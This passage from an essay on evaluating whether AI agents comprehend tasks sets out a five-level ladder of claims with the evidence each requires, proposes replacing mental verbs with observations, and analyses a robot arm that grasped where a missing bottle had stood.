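If any failure could be due to some hidden obstacle, no failure would ever count against comprehension. We should therefore treat each of these defences as a prediction that performance will recover once the obstacle is removed. Someone who blames the knob should test that skill separately, and someone who blames a limit of 32 turns should allow more. If performance doesn't recover, the defence fails and the case against comprehension becomes stronger.

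The pattern of an agent's errors is also limited evidence of comprehension. Queloz and Beckmann list patterned errors among the signs of understanding, since an agent with a model should go wrong where its model does, while an agent without one should fail erratically. But a robot arm that always closes where the bottle used to stand makes a very regular error, and it would do so whether it had an outdated model or only a memorised path.

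None of these explanations for a failure shows that the agent is competent at the task. If a robot drops the full mug, it isn't competent at lifting full mugs, whatever it represents about weight. An engineer deciding whether to deploy it may not need to know more. The cause matters when the engineer wants to repair the robot or predict what else it will drop.

### A ladder of claims

Most arguments about whether an agent comprehends a task would be easier to settle if people said which claim they were making. The table lists five such claims, from least to most demanding.

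| Claim about the agent | Evidence required | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It succeeds on these tasks | A success rate, the number of attempts and the conditions, with a reliable grader | A clearly lower rate on new attempts under the same conditions |
| 2. It survives this family of changes | Success before and after changes sampled from a family defined in advance, each with a known solution | A large loss on an identifiable part of the family, even if the average stays high |
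| 3. It acts differently when this outcome changes | Pairs of attempts that differ only in that outcome, and control pairs that don't differ | Actions that differ no more than in the control pairs |
| 4. It predicts the effect of an unseen change | Correct forecasts or first actions after a kind of change absent from training | Failure on such changes, or equal success by a lookup controller with the same data |
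| 5. It uses an internal representation of the dependency | Edits to that representation that alter actions as the dependency implies | Random edits that work equally well, or unchanged actions after researchers remove the representation |

Even claim 1 needs care when the sample is small. A robot that succeeds on 100 of 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3%, because a robot that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of succeeding on all 100.

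For claim 2, researchers should report changes that call for a new action separately from those that don't. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe an example from simulated walking robots. A simple open-loop controller, which swings the legs in a fixed rhythm, was competitive with trained policies on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the trained policies got much worse, but the open-loop controller kept working with the same rhythm because it didn't use the sensors.

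An agent can meet Claim 3 and still fail the task, because the claim concerns only its actions. The control pairs matter because most agents' actions vary a little even when nothing has changed. Suppose two attempts with the bottle in the same place produce paths that differ by 3 centimetres on average. If the paths differ by 3.2 centimetres when the bottle has moved 20 centimetres, the arm has hardly responded. A difference of 15 centimetres towards the bottle's new position would be a clear response.

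Timing matters for claim 4 because an agent that tries the locked door, then the window, then the second door may have found the answer by trial and error. To test prediction, researchers can tell or show the agent what has changed and score its first action, much as the devaluation experiments scored rats before they received any food. A forecast in words also counts as a prediction, but researchers should check that the agent acts on it, since an agent that can explain something may still fail to apply it.

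Claim 5 takes more than finding and editing a single fact. If researchers change "unlocked" to "locked" inside Robot C and it goes to the second door, that shows only that it uses information about the lock. To show that it uses the dependency between doors and rooms, they could edit the entry recording that the second door leads to the same room. If Robot C then stops using that door as a detour but still uses it to reach other places, the dependency guides its route. The network trained on taxi rides passed a test of this general kind for position, and the Sokoban agent passed one for its plans. For agents built on language models, van Duijn and colleagues report that evidence from inside the model is mostly absent.

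A higher claim can be true of a system even when a lower one is not. The taxi network, for example, used its encoded position but still failed many detours. Comprehension as defined here requires both claims 4 and 5. Brandom and Koralus could require only claim 4, and Dennett could accept partial success on several claims as a degree of comprehension. Searle would say that even claim 5 leaves out what he means by understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer treat failure at claim 2 as evidence against claim 5. It is some evidence, but much weaker than a test of claim 5 itself.

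### Replacing mental vocabulary

People often make a strong claim by accident, simply by choosing an ordinary verb. "The robot didn't notice" sounds like a description of what happened, but it implies something about what the robot registered. The computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised a version of this habit decades ago under the name *wishful mnemonics*. A programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to feel that it understands. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss alternatives, such as replacing "the AI system knows the answer" with a statement that its output contains the answer. The same approach works for agents:

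| Mental phrase | What the researcher observed | Evidence needed to say more |
|---|---|---|
| "It did not notice the change" | Its actions did not change after the observation | Whether its activations distinguish the changed scene from the original |
| "It assumed the door was unlocked" | It pushed the door without checking the lock | Whether it checks when locked doors are common |
| "It wanted the gem" | It went to the gem in most trials | Whether it follows the gem to new places |
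| "It realised the tool was broken" | After two failed calls, it switched to another tool | Whether it switches equally often after successful calls |
| "It gave up" | It stopped with turns remaining | Whether it stops less often when success is still possible |
| "It understands the floor plan" | It took the second door after the first one stayed shut | Claims 4 and 5 for that building |

The plainer description, "did not notice", can omit useful detail because it covers several faults that need different repairs. A researcher who has tested whether the change was missing from the camera image, or was registered and then overridden, should report the result.

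Mental terms can also help us predict behavior. Dennett pointed out that it is often easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by tracing its code. "Trying to run right" describes the CoinRun agents better than any list of button presses because it lets us predict what they do in new levels. Freire and colleagues accept such shorthand when its scope is explicit. A sensible rule is to use a mental verb only when the writer could, if asked, replace it with an observation. "It is trying to run right" passes because someone can move the coin and watch, while "It doesn't care about the coin" adds nothing testable.

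### The robot and the missing bottle

In LIBERO-PRO's demonstration, a robot arm closed its gripper where a bottle of salad dressing had stood, although the bottle was gone. The published evidence supports neither the claim that the robot thought the bottle was still there nor the claim that it had no idea what a bottle was.

Claim 1 holds for the original tasks. Claim 2 holds for OpenVLA and π0 when objects look different but not when they change places. For π0.5, whether Claim 2 holds also depends on how far the target moves.

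The demonstration bears on claim 3 because it suggests that the arm's path barely depended on seeing the bottle. But it doesn't show how often this happens, and the arm had no way to decline the task. A better experiment would give the arm a "stop" action, train it to use that action when other objects are missing, and then remove the bottle in half of 200 attempts. If it stopped about equally often with and without the bottle, claim 3 would not hold for the arm with respect to this outcome.

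If the robot stopped only when the bottle was missing, it might have learned only to stop when the named object isn't in the image. To test claim 4, researchers could put the bottle behind a clear screen, having used no screens in training. A robot with that rule would reach for the bottle and hit the screen, while one that had modelled what a grasp requires would stop or reach around it.

Testing Claim 5 requires access to the network. If a probe can't detect from the activations whether the bottle is present, the network may not have picked up the information from the camera, or researchers may have looked in the wrong place. If the probe can detect it, but editing that signal doesn't change the arm's path, the network probably carries the information without using it. In π0.5, a learned link usually overrode such information, but nobody has shown that the arm in the demonstration failed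 for the same reason. Until someone does, we can say only that the arm's movements hardly changed when the bottle was removed.
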